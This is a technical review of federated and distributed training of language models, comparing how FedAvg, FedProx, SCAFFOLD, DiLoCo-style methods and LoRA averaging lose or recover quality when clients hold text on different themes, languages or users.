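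Most of the runs, including those in the table, began from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps on the whole corpus, including text from every cluster. At the paper's batch size of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 12.6 billion tokens, or 84 for each of the model's 150 million parameters. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so by that measure the model was thoroughly trained before any client specialised.

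The themes were also broad. With eight clusters, the average client still had an eighth of a general web crawl, which is a lot of ordinary prose on many subjects, so no client's data was as narrow as that of a hospital with only clinical notes.

Douillard and colleagues trained small models, of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, on clustered shards. With eight clients, these beat a single client by 4.3, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent respectively. The larger models gained at least as much from federation as the smaller ones, but the researchers compared clustered with random shards only for the 150-million model. They suspected that averaging on the server would cause less interference in larger models, and said this still needed testing.

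### Splits by source and by language

In *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) split the data more sharply, giving each of eight clients a different source from the Pile, an open collection of English text. The sources were Wikipedia, arXiv papers, old books from Project Gutenberg, Hacker News, medical papers, US court opinions, philosophy papers and Stack Exchange. The researchers used their system, Photon, to train models of 75 and 125 million parameters, again with 500 local steps per round.

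Perplexity was very high in the first rounds, because averaging models that had each been trained on a different source produced a poor model. The clients then converged on a common model. Final perplexity was about 35 for the smaller model and 30 for the larger, close to that of centralised training.

The centralised run was a weak standard to match, though. Its activations (the numbers that pass between layers) grew sharply towards the end of training, which is a known warning sign of collapse.

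Sani and colleagues also trained models with 1.3, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but only on random shards of C4. The larger models got past the unstable phase in fewer rounds: the 1.3-billion model needed four, and the 75-million model more than twenty. The 3- and 7-billion models also reached lower perplexity than their centralised counterparts. These results are encouraging for federations whose clients hold distinct themes, but the experiments did not test that case. The 7-billion model was also far from fully trained. It scored 26.3 per cent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25.

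Several of the same researchers got much worse results in a second study, *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2024). They built one federation from general web text, Wikipedia, medical papers and medical abstracts, and another from French, Italian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian web text. They tested every model on each client's held-out text and averaged the perplexities. Their method, WorldLM, arranges clients in a tree and lets each keep a partly personal version of the model's last one to three blocks of layers. The standard federated method in the table is FedAvg with server momentum.

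| Data | Parameters | Standard federated | WorldLM | Local | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile sources | 75M | 107.3 | 73.8 | 40.7 | 85.8 |
| Pile sources | 125M | 53.9 | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Four languages | 250M | 153.3 | 80.5 | 45.5 | 72.2 |
| C4, random shards | 75M | 145.3 | 167.3 | – | 67.0 |

Standard federated training had 1.25 times the perplexity of centralised training with the smaller model on Pile sources, 1.8 times with the larger one, and 2.1 times on data split by language. The ratio was 2.2 with random shards, where no client had a theme, so the loss is hard to attribute to the themes.

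Short training is a more likely cause of the gap. The 75-million-parameter runs lasted 12 rounds, while Sani and colleagues found that clients training a model of that size on random shards needed more than 20 rounds to reach agreement. After 40 rounds, their gap to centralised training on C4 was at most about ten perplexity points, compared with 78 here.

WorldLM's advantage depended on grouping similar clients. When Iacob and colleagues swapped Wikipedia with the medical abstracts, so that the tree no longer grouped the medical clients, WorldLM's perplexity rose from 73.8 to 140.1, which is worse than the 107.3 of standard federated training.

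### Did the large runs use different data?

Since 2024, training with infrequent communication has worked for much larger models. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) used the method to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which gradually caught up with a centralised run on a similar computing budget when using 500 local steps. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted formulas that predict DiLoCo's loss from model size. The formulas predicted that DiLoCo would often reach a lower loss than centralised training on the same number of tokens, and larger runs confirmed this while using less than a hundredth of the communication.

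Four larger projects followed the same general approach. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on machines on three continents, each working alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let eight clients continue when others failed or fell behind. The runs in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) were open to anyone with suitable hardware.

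| Project | Parameters | How the text was divided |
|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 10 billion | One data mixture for the whole run |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo* | Up to 9 billion | Separate shards of one text-and-image mixture |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Subsets of one web corpus, some possibly overlapping |
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | Shards of one corpus of educational web pages |

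Distributed pre-training has produced models of good quality. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for centralised training. Lidin and colleagues' model scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for the centrally trained LLaMA-2-70B, but Lidin and colleagues' model did worse on other tests, and the two were trained on different data. Avraham and colleagues' run stayed close to a centralised reference.

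These results are evidence about the effects of infrequent communication and unreliable hardware. Participants did not bring text on subjects of their own in any of the four. Volunteers supplied computers to three of them, and the organisers supplied the data.

Lidin and colleagues' protection against cheating depends on each participant's update lowering the loss more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. A validator checks for this and penalises participants whose updates do the opposite. The validator needs to read the assigned text to do this, so participants with private text would have to reveal it.

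FlexOlmo, a large project from the Allen Institute for AI, used data from separate owners, but it joins modules that the owners train separately instead of averaging their models. In Charles and colleagues' federation of web domains, the server averaged the clients' models after only four local steps per round.

In the most direct recent test, *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 15 million parameters on five clients of unequal speed. They used asynchronous training, in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, and noted that few researchers had examined it with non-IID data. The final loss was between 7.35 and 7.89 with IID data, depending on the method, and between 7.91 and 8.29 with one language per client. The increase for each method was between 0.40 and 0.56, which makes perplexity 1.5 to 1.75 times higher.

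Even the best of these losses corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,560, so the models had barely begun to learn, and the ratio may not hold for a trained model. The experiment does show that when each client has its own theme, the themes on slower computers count for less in training, a problem that does not appear with random shards. The English client was the fastest and sent 58 per cent of all updates, while the two slowest clients sent 12 per cent between them, so the server was training mostly on English.

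### What the loss depends on

When Douillard and colleagues raised the number of local steps on clustered shards from 50 to 1,000, perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent. The same increase would make the heterogeneity term in the convergence bound about 400 times larger at a fixed step size, so the bound is a poor guide here. Exchanging updates more often than every 500 steps brought little benefit. These results come from a model that was already well trained at the start, and Sani and colleagues' rough first rounds suggest that 500 local steps do more harm early in training.

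DiLoCo also worked from random weights, though perplexity was about 0.1 higher than in the standard run. This gap understates the disadvantage of a random start, because the random-start run used about 31 per cent more computing power. Both runs lasted 88,000 steps, but eight clients trained throughout the random-start run, while in the standard run one machine did the first 24,000 steps and eight clients did the rest.

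DiLoCo's usual starting model had also seen every theme already, an advantage that a real federation starting from a public model may lack.

Studies disagree about which server optimiser works best. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly and momentum worked best. Sani and colleagues found that plain averaging gave the lowest final perplexity, while momentum sped up the start but then made the weights grow until training diverged. One difference is that clients in DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues' method, keep AdamW's internal averages from round to round, whereas Sani and colleagues recommend resetting them. Neither study compares optimisers on both themed and random shards, but Piaseczny and colleagues do so for nine algorithms with Mamba2.

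Douillard et al. and Sani et al. scored the shared model on text that mixes themes, which can hide worse quality on one theme. Suppose there are eight themes of equal size, each with a perplexity of 15. If one rises to 18.3 and the other seven fall to 14.6, the perplexity of the mixture is still about 15, even though the perplexity for one client's theme has risen by 22 per cent.

Iacob and colleagues evaluated models on each client's own text, and local training had the lowest perplexity wherever they tested it. With the larger model on Pile sources, its perplexity was 24.8 to 29.6 lower than that of centralised training. A client that only wanted a model of its own subject would therefore have done better training alone. The comparison does not cover other clients' subjects, to which the researchers expect the local models to generalise badly. Local models also overfitted the small Bulgarian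 and Ukrainian datasets towards the end of training.

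## How much quality is lost when a model is fine-tuned on single-topic or single-user data?

Federated fine-tuning usually produces a better general assistant than one client could train alone, but a slightly worse one than centralised training would. Results on a client's own theme are less favourable. In *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), eight clients each had a large dataset in a single language, and every client's own model beat the shared model in that language.

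### Real conversations in FedLLM-Bench

FedLLM-Bench, the 2024 benchmark in which Ye and colleagues divide text by person, has four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Clients | Samples | Average per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-WildChat | Conversations with ChatGPT | 100 | 52,703 | 527 |
| Fed-ChatbotIT | Single questions, each with the answer the user preferred | 237 | 6,166 | 26 |
| Fed-Aya | Instructions and answers in eight languages | 38 | 25,513 | 671 |
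| Fed-ChatbotPA | Questions with a preferred and a rejected answer | 747 | 9,508 | 13 |

Fed-WildChat comes closest to giving each client one person's chats. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA, using ten local steps per round. In the single-turn run, which used one question and answer at a time, the server drew five of 100 clients in each of 100 rounds. In the multi-turn run, which used whole conversations, it drew three of 50 clients in each of 50 rounds. For the local baseline, they picked two clients at random, trained a model on each one's data alone and averaged the two models' scores.

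GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The questions came from MT-Bench (80 general questions, each with a follow-up), a similar set called Vicuna, and 50 held-out samples of the dataset.

| Training data | Test | Local | FedAvg | Six other federated methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | MT-Bench, first question only | 4.15 | 4.81 | 4.52–4.86 |
| Single-turn | Vicuna | 7.03 | 7.99 | 7.76–8.07 |
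| Single-turn | Held-out samples | 4.50 | 5.88 | 5.48–5.93 |
| Multi-turn | MT-Bench, both questions | 3.27 | 3.99 | 3.65–3.84 |
| Multi-turn | Held-out samples | 4.68 | 5.86 | 4.96–5.34 |

All seven federated methods beat local training on every test. Besides plain FedAvg, they included two that correct client drift during local training and four that change how the server applies the updates. None of these six matched FedAvg on multi-turn data, and no single method was best on every single-turn test.

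Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons the corrections did not help, but tested neither. Starting from a pre-trained model may already reduce the harm from differences between clients. Clients that train only a small adapter for ten steps may also have little chance to overfit their own data, which would leave little drift to correct.

Results from robot-control models built on language models support the first explanation. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared federated with centralised fine-tuning on eight clients. The two larger models succeeded on 97.5 and 91.0 per cent of tasks after federated training, against 97.0 and 96.75 after centralised training. A smaller model, SmolVLA, succeeded on 75.25 per cent after federated training, against 90.0 after centralised training. The paper attributes the difference between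 models to the strength of their pre-training, but they also differ in size and design, so pre-training may not fully explain it. FedAvg again did as well as the more elaborate methods.

### What the chat results leave open

The local baseline in FedLLM-Bench is weak because it gets much less training. At a batch size of 16, the single-turn federated run processed 80,000 samples, while a typical client training alone made five passes over about 527 samples, or roughly 2,600 in total. Some of the shared model's advantage therefore comes from about 30 times as much training, in addition to the wider range of text.

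Small differences between methods are also unreliable. In the privacy experiment on the same dataset, two clients training alone scored 3.54 and 4.09 on MT-Bench, and FedAvg without added noise scored 4.69, compared with 4.81 in the main run. *FedDQC* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.48 with the same dataset and base model. The settings were not identical, but the difference of about 0.33 between 4.48 and 4.81 is as large as the gap between the best and worst federated methods on multi-turn data.

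The training answers in Fed-WildChat came from ChatGPT, so fine-tuning teaches Llama 2 to imitate one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model then grades the result. Higher grades could also partly reflect a style familiar to the grader. On Fed-ChatbotIT, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed between 46.0 and 46.5 per cent for every method, including local training. Fine-tuning evidently changed how the model answered more than what it knew. Clients with different interests can all teach the same way of answering, so this is a mild test of what happens when themes conflict.

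The published tables also include neither a centralised baseline nor a run with conversations shuffled among clients. They show that joining the federation was better than training alone, but not how much quality was lost because each person's conversations stayed separate.

### How close does federated fine-tuning come to centralised training?

Other studies do include that comparison, though mostly for clients in the same field. Sherpa.ai (2026), in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, tested its own commercial platform on medical exam questions and financial sentiment. The company divided each dataset among five simulated institutions and fine-tuned nine models for four rounds, with one pass over the local data in each round. Averaged over the nine models with LoRA, accuracy on the medical tests looked like this:

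| Training | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| One institution alone | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Federated | 63.0% | 66.1% |
| Centralised | 63.7% | 68.3% |

The loss from federation was 0.7 and 2.2 points, while the gain over training alone was about 10 and 15.

However, these institutions' data did not differ by theme. Sherpa.ai divided the medical questions using a Dirichlet split over the letter of the correct answer, so one institution might have mostly questions whose answer is B and another mostly D. A model trained on such data can learn to favour one letter, which lowers its score on a balanced test. This makes local training look worse than it would for hospitals with different specialties, whose questions should have evenly spread answer letters.

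Du and colleagues compared shuffled and non-IID splits, again within one dataset at a time. FedAvg's accuracy on medical questions was 75.0 per cent with the shuffled split and 74.7 per cent with the non-IID split. Its score on descriptions of molecules was the same with both. Its accuracy on maths word problems fell from 29.9 to 25.2 per cent, but the test has only 254 questions, so the drop amounts to 12 questions. Each question has five options, so both scores are close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

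Low-quality data did more damage than the way the data was split among clients. When Du and colleagues replaced half of the medical data with low-quality examples, accuracy fell to 68.1 per cent even with a shuffled split. On Fed-WildChat, training on the better-matched questions and answers first raised the MT-Bench score from 4.48 to 4.78.

The radio and telecoms offices in *GuidaPA* differ in subject. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues scored the chatbot's answers by their overlap with reference answers. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, BLEU-4 counts shared four-word sequences, and METEOR also accepts synonyms.

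| Model (cerbero-7b-openchat) | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.5 | 27.0 | 41.8 |
| Federated | 61.1 | 45.0 | 63.9 |
| Centralised | 62.2 | 50.9 | 64.2 |

Federated training recovered nearly all of the gain in ROUGE-1 and METEOR but only about three quarters of the gain in BLEU-4. The test set is a fifth of 77 samples (about 15 questions), so one good or bad answer can move an average by several points. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues present the result mainly as evidence of feasibility. They did not train a model on either office's data alone, so it is unclear whether either office gained from the other's data.

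Models with similar average scores can also perform differently on each office's questions. Of the eight base models, cerbero-7b and cerbero-7b-openchat had almost the same federated ROUGE-1 score, at 61.14 and 61.10. On the telecoms office's questions, cerbero-7b scored 52.8 and cerbero-7b-openchat scored 59.5. On the radio office's questions, cerbero-7b scored 68.9 and cerbero-7b-openchat scored 62.6.

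### One subject or task per client

In a sharper test, *Federated Nested Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided MMLU by subject among five clients: law and ethics, humanities, science, mathematics and computing, and medicine and psychology. Each client had up to 2,000 training questions and about 200 test questions from its own subjects. The clients fine-tuned LoRA adapters, the server averaged them, and each client tested the averaged adapter on its test questions.

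With Qwen2.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the averaged adapter scored 47.0 per cent on law and ethics, 72.5 on humanities, 53.0 on science, 48.6 on mathematics and computing, and 69.0 on medicine and psychology. Replacing clients' own adapters with one made by ordinary averaging lowered accuracy, more for some clients than for others. FedProx, which holds clients close to the shared model, had the same average accuracy as FedAvg, 58.0 per cent. With a smaller Llama model, FedProx scored 38.2 per cent and FedAvg 41.2.

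The researchers' own method adds a memory that changes as the model reads, and the server averages the rules for updating that memory. This averaging caused almost no loss, but the method's average accuracy with Qwen was 58.9 per cent, less than a point above FedAvg, and that difference is within the noise for about 1,000 questions. Its clients' own adapters must therefore also have scored about 59 per cent. Ordinary adapters lost more than a point through averaging, so they must have scored higher than that beforehand. So a method can show a small loss because its clients' own adapters were less good to begin with.

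The loss is easier to see when clients have different tasks. *FLAME* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split twelve clients evenly across four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and classifying the sentiment of tweets. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 78.45 per cent on the clients' own tasks after local training and 73.58 per cent after FedAvg, a loss of 4.9 points. Other methods that produced one shared adapter lost up to 17.2 points.

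Each client shared its task with two others, so federation could have helped by giving it more relevant data. Any gain from this was smaller than the loss from averaging with the nine clients that had other tasks. Different subjects should conflict less than different tasks, because clients with different subjects still train the model to give the same kind of answer.

### General quality and quality on a client's own theme

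These results seem to contradict FedLLM-Bench, but the studies compare the shared model with local training in different ways. Suppose there are $K$ clients with one theme each. Let $S_{jk}$ be the score of client $j$'s own model on theme $k$, and $F_k$ the score of the shared model on theme $k$. The three averages to compare are

$$\text{local, all themes} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{jk}, \qquad \text{local, own theme} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kk}, \qquad \text{shared} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k$$

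The first average measures how well a typical client's model answers all clients' questions. The second measures how well each model answers the questions its own client is likely to have. A shared model can score above the first average but below the second. FedLLM-Bench's general tests resemble the first comparison, while Xiang and colleagues make the second.

Sant and colleagues' language experiment allows both comparisons on the same models. They fine-tuned Salamandra, a two-billion-parameter multilingual model, on translations of the Alpaca instruction set. Each of the eight clients had 48,960 training examples, all in one language. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference.

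| Language | Client's own model | FedAvg | Centralised | Loss from own model to FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.351 | 0.330 | 0.353 | 6% |
| Spanish | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.258 | 8% |
| German | 0.212 | 0.194 | 0.223 | 8% |
| Catalan | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 6% |
| Danish | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.231 | 17% |
| Serbian | 0.207 | 0.162 | 0.203 | 22% |
| Croatian | 0.211 | 0.174 | 0.217 | 18% |
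| Basque | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.147 | 23% |

The shared model did better across all eight languages, averaging 0.203 against 0.184 for the clients' own models. However, each client's model beat the shared one in that client's language, where the clients' models averaged 0.232. The losses were largest for Danish and for Serbian, Croatian and Basque, the three languages with the least pre-training data. This fits the idea that pre-training protects the themes the model already knows.

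Centralised training matched or beat the clients' own models in every language except Serbian. So the model had enough capacity for all the languages, and text in other languages even helped a little, though FedAvg did not produce this benefit.

Part of the reason may be that federated training stopped early. Clients stopped after one check without improvement, while local training stopped only after five in a row. The federated run took 6 per cent as many training steps as the centralised one. Sant and colleagues think drift caused this early plateau by making the shared model settle at a biased point, but the stricter stopping rule would also have shortened training.

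To separate the effect of language, they swapped text between clients while keeping each dataset the same size. When only 15 per cent of each client's text was reserved for its main language and the rest was a mixture, FedAvg's average rose from 0.203 to 0.221. This recovered about half of the gap to centralised training (0.237), but took 6.8 times as many steps. The swap measures the harm but isn't a practical remedy, because real clients can't exchange private text. The rest of the gap remained even though the clients had nearly the same mix of languages, so language differences explain only some of the loss.

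Languages are an imperfect stand-in for subjects, because the clients had translations of the same instruction set and so shared subjects and tasks but few words. Clients with different subjects in one language would share many words but few subjects. Because of the translations, an example in one client's test set could also appear in another client's training set in a different language, as Sant and colleagues acknowledge. That would favour the federated and centralised models over local ones.

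### When does a client do better alone?

Fed-Aya gives the opposite result on a client's own language. For each of its eight languages, Ye and colleagues trained one randomly chosen client alone and had GPT-4 grade every model in all eight:

| Study | Local, all languages | Local, own language | FedAvg | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (grade from 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 4.26 | 4.90 | – |
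| Sant and colleagues (ROUGE-L) | 0.184 | 0.232 | 0.203 | 0.237 |

In Fed-Aya, training each client's model only on its own data hardly specialised it in that client's language. On English questions, the Chinese client's model scored 8.10, compared with 7.20 for the English client's model. The Telugu client's model had the lowest Telugu score of all eight. FedAvg beat the clients' own models in six languages and was within 0.05 points of them in the other two, Arabic and Spanish.

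The amount of data is the most likely reason for the difference. A Fed-Aya client has 671 examples on average, while Sant and colleagues' clients have about 73 times as many. A few hundred examples are enough to teach a model to follow instructions but probably too few to improve its command of a language, so a small client has little specialised skill to lose when the server averages its model with others. A client with tens of thousands of examples on its theme has more to lose. This explanation is untested, because the two studies also differ in base model, grading and number of training steps, and neither varied the size of the clients' datasets.

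Limiting the federation to clients with the same language made little difference overall. Across seven languages, same-language federation scored 5.36, compared with 5.31 for FedAvg over all clients and 4.69 for local training. It did better in Arabic, Spanish, French and Chinese, and worse in English, Portuguese and Russian.

Whether a client should prefer its own model also depends on what the client will use it for. *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained each client on one task and then tested it on all of them. Performance fell sharply for local models and for most methods that give each client a personal version of the shared model. A hospital that uses its model only on clinical notes can ignore this weakness. But a person whose past chats are mostly about cooking may later ask about a tax form, and the shared model is likely to answer that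 question better.

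## Can a better way of combining updates recover the loss?

Better ways of combining updates can often recover the lost quality in models trained from scratch. When Piaseczny and colleagues gave each of four clients a different text domain, perplexity with FedAvg was a third higher than when all clients had the same mixture. With FedProx, which adds one term to each client's training loss, the rise was 9 per cent. But on pre-trained models, such methods score about the same as plain FedAvg. Fine-tuning with LoRA adds a separate averaging error, and fixes for it have so far brought gains that are small or hard to attribute.

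Most of these methods limit how far a client's model moves, correct its direction, or change what the server does with the average update.

### Limiting how far a client moves

FedProx keeps the server's averaging as it is and adds a penalty to each client's loss $f_k$, so that during local training client $k$ minimises

$$f_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w - w^{t}\|^2$$

$w^t$ is the shared model at the start of the round and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient is $\lambda(w-w^t)$, so the further a client's copy gets from the shared model, the harder the penalty pulls it back.

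In the earlier example with one parameter, ten local steps left FedAvg at 0.604 instead of the joint optimum of 0.8 because the two clients' losses had different curvatures, 1 and 4. FedProx adds $\lambda$ to both curvatures. With $\lambda = 4$ they become 5 and 8, which are much closer in proportion, and the shared model settles at 0.714. Training is slower, however, because each round leaves 65 per cent of the distance to the settling point, compared with 18 per cent for FedAvg. A stronger penalty would bring the model closer to 0.8 but slow it down further.

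### Correcting the client's direction

SCAFFOLD changes each local step instead:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\nabla f_k(w) - c_k + c\big)$$

The vector $c_k$ is a stored estimate of client $k$'s gradient at the shared model, and $c$ is the average of all clients' estimates. Subtracting $c_k$ removes the pull of the client's own data, and adding $c$ replaces it with the average pull of all clients' data.

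In the example, A's gradient at 0.8 is $+0.8$ and B's is $-0.8$, so $c$ is zero and the corrected gradient is zero for both clients. Neither client moves from 0.8, however many steps it takes, so training settles at exactly that value. With up-to-date estimates, each round overshoots 0.8 slightly and leaves only 12 per cent of the previous distance to it, so SCAFFOLD is both faster and more accurate than FedAvg here. It needs extra storage and traffic because $c_k$ is as large as the model. The estimates also become outdated, particularly on phones that join one round in a hundred.

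FedDyn combines a penalty like FedProx's with a correction. Client $k$ keeps a vector $\nu_k$, which starts at zero, and minimises

$$f_k(w) - \langle \nu_k, w\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w-w^t\|^2$$

where $\langle \nu_k, w\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. After local training has produced $w_k$, the client updates its vector:

$$\nu_k \leftarrow \nu_k - \lambda\,(w_k - w^t)$$

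If the client trained to the minimum, the gradient of its objective is zero there, so $\nabla f_k(w_k)$ equals the new $\nu_k$. The client has therefore stored its own gradient at the point where it stopped, and the next round's objective cancels that gradient. The server keeps the average $\nu$ of these vectors and sets the shared model to the clients' average minus $\nu/\lambda$. If training settles with every client at the shared model, $\nu$ must be zero. The clients' gradients then average to zero, which is the condition for the joint optimum.

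The same formulas make FedDyn overshoot in the first round, moving the shared model twice as far as the clients' average update. The vectors start at zero, so after one round with average update $\Delta$ the server holds $\nu = -\lambda\Delta$, and subtracting $\nu/\lambda$ adds $\Delta$ a second time.

### Changing the server's step

Server optimisers treat the average update $\Delta$ as if it were a gradient. FedAdam applies the Adam rule to it, parameter by parameter, with two running averages $m$ and $v$:

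$$m \leftarrow a\,m + (1-a)\Delta, \qquad v \leftarrow b\,v + (1-b)\Delta^2, \qquad w^{t+1} = w^t + \eta_s\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\tau}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ set how quickly the server forgets earlier rounds, $\eta_s$ is the server's step size, and $\tau$ prevents division by zero. DiLoCo's server uses momentum, as described earlier. FedExP multiplies the average update by

$$\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{\sum_k p_k\|\Delta_k\|^2}{2\,\|\Delta\|^2}\Big\}$$

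The server multiplies its step by a factor that is large when the clients' updates $\Delta_k$ are long but mostly cancel. For example, it doubles the step when there are four equally long updates at right angles to each other.

Like DiLoCo's momentum, these methods cannot remove the bias from drift, because the average update is zero where FedAvg settles.

### Six text domains, trained from scratch

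Piaseczny and colleagues compared nine methods on Mamba2 models of 14.7 and 20.3 million parameters, starting from random weights. Four clients trained for 50 rounds of 64, 128 or 256 local steps. Each client had at most about 7,400 training sequences of 512 tokens, so in the longest runs it went through its text about 14 times. At $\beta = 0.7$, a client drew 70 per cent of its text from its main domain and 10 per cent from each of the other three domains in that run. The researchers ran every configuration with three random seeds, measured the shared model's perplexity on all clients' held-out text, and averaged it over the last ten rounds.

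| Method | Perplexity, $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.7$ | $\beta=1$ | Change from FedAvg, $\beta=0$ | Change from FedAvg, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 45.4 | 45.8 | 60.7 | – | – |
| FedProx | 36.9 | 36.5 | 40.2 | −17.0% | −34.4% |
| FedDyn | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.0 | −2.2% | −35.4% |
| SCAFFOLD | 46.9 | 45.2 | 49.7 | +4.0% | −19.4% |
| DiLoCo-style momentum | 46.1 | 46.2 | 61.3 | +2.0% | +1.5% |
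| FedAdam | 53.0 | 50.8 | 61.7 | +17.2% | +0.6% |
| FedExP | 45.2 | 45.2 | 68.9 | −0.4% | +14.6% |

(The last two columns average the percentage changes over 24 configurations, so they differ slightly from what the perplexities alone would give.)

The FedAvg row best shows how much themes matter. Going from identical mixtures to 70 per cent specialisation raised perplexity by 1 per cent, and going to complete specialisation raised it by 34 per cent. A modest amount of shared text prevented nearly all of the loss.

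At full specialisation, the results fit the theory fairly well. Methods that limit or correct the clients' movement helped, and those that change only the server's step did not. FedProx reduced the perplexity increase caused by specialisation from 15.3 points to 3.3. SCAFFOLD outperformed FedAvg in 23 of 24 configurations at $\beta = 1$ but did worse than it in 22 of 24 at $\beta = 0$, where the clients had no systematic differences to correct. The researchers damped SCAFFOLD heavily in these tests, multiplying its correction by 0.01 and refreshing the estimates only every 4 to 16 rounds.

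FedDyn and SCAFFOLD also helped more when clients trained for longer before sharing updates. As local steps rose from 64 to 256, FedDyn's advantage over FedAvg grew from 12 to 22 per cent and SCAFFOLD's from 4.5 to 10 per cent, while FedProx's stayed between 24 and 27 per cent.

FedDyn is a poor choice for short runs. After the first round its perplexity was about eight times FedAvg's, as its doubled first step would suggest, and it didn't fall below FedAvg's until the fourth round. FedDyn also improved as the clients became more different, which looks odd, but the researchers tuned its penalty strength separately for each value of $\beta$, so the three figures in its row come from differently tuned versions.

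Part of FedProx's gain is unrelated to differences in theme, since it lowered perplexity by 17 per cent even when clients had identical mixtures. All methods used the same fixed local learning rate of 0.001. A lower or gradually falling rate would also have limited how far the clients' models moved, and might have given FedAvg some of the same benefit. FedAvg had no settings to tune, whereas FedProx's result is the best of five penalty strengths, chosen by the same perplexity that the table reports. This slightly favours the tuned methods, but it can't explain a gap of a third when perplexities varied by less than one point between seeds.

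The comparison also has no centralised baseline. FedProx with one domain per client (40.2) beat FedAvg with identical mixtures (45.4), but the results don't show how much better a single model trained on the pooled text would have done.

The researchers also trained a version with attention layers in place of Mamba2 layers, at $\beta = 0.7$ and 64 local steps. FedProx still lowered perplexity by 18 per cent, but SCAFFOLD lowered it by only 1 per cent. Among the server methods, FedExP was 5 per cent better than FedAvg, but DiLoCo-style momentum was 14 per cent worse and FedAdam 40 per cent worse. This model lacked the feed-forward layers of a normal transformer, and the researchers did not retune the methods for it, so only FedProx's advantage has clearly carried over to attention.

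Momentum performed poorly for Piaseczny and colleagues but worked best in DiLoCo's original experiments. These results do not contradict each other, because the setups differed. DiLoCo's clients kept their optimiser's internal averages between rounds, whereas Piaseczny and colleagues restarted the optimiser each round and trained far smaller models for far fewer steps.

### Why pre-trained models show almost no difference

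FedLLM-Bench compared FedAvg with FedProx, SCAFFOLD and four server optimisers, none of which showed a clear advantage on real conversations. They did little better on Fed-Aya, where Ye and colleagues recorded average grades of 4.90 for FedAvg, 4.92 for FedProx and 4.97 for SCAFFOLD. FedAdam was last with 4.71. In a separate task that trained models to prefer the answers users had chosen, FedAvg scored 5.75, FedProx 5.78 and SCAFFOLD 5.77. Differences this small are well within the benchmark's noise.

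The Mamba2 settings make their two suggested reasons, the pre-trained start and the short local training of a small adapter, more convincing. An Adam-type optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. Ye and colleagues used ten steps at a rate of 0.00002, so a parameter could move by about 0.0002 in a round, too little for a penalty on movement to have much effect. In the Mamba2 runs it could move by 0.064 at 64 steps and 0.256 at 256, at least 300 times as far. The comparison is rough, because Ye and colleagues trained adapters and the Mamba2 runs were of whole models.

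A model trained from scratch also has much more to learn during local training. At $\beta = 1$, one client has only computer code from which to learn to predict text, and another has only encyclopedia articles. Llama 2 had already learned to predict both kinds of text before the first round.

The two results are therefore compatible, but they leave open whether FedProx or SCAFFOLD would help clients that have plenty of text on one theme and train locally for a long time. This seems plausible for clients like those of Sant and colleagues, which had large single-language datasets and a pre-trained model, and all of which lost quality to averaging. FedLLM-Bench does not test this case, because its clients have little data and take few steps.

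### The extra error from averaging LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning with LoRA has a problem that none of these methods addresses. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately is not the same as averaging their products, as the earlier example with factors of $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ showed. For any set of clients, with weights $p_k$ that sum to one and average factors $\bar B$ and $\bar A$, the error is

$$\bar B \bar A - \sum_k p_k B_k A_k = -\sum_k p_k\,(B_k - \bar B)(A_k - \bar A)$$

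The right-hand side is zero if all clients have the same $A$ or the same $B$, and otherwise depends on how far both factors have spread across clients. If clients move apart steadily, doubling the local steps doubles both brackets and quadruples the error. In *CFLoRA*, Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) also attribute the error to the number of local steps and the differences between clients' data. The error should therefore be larger when clients have different themes than when they have the same mixture of themes.

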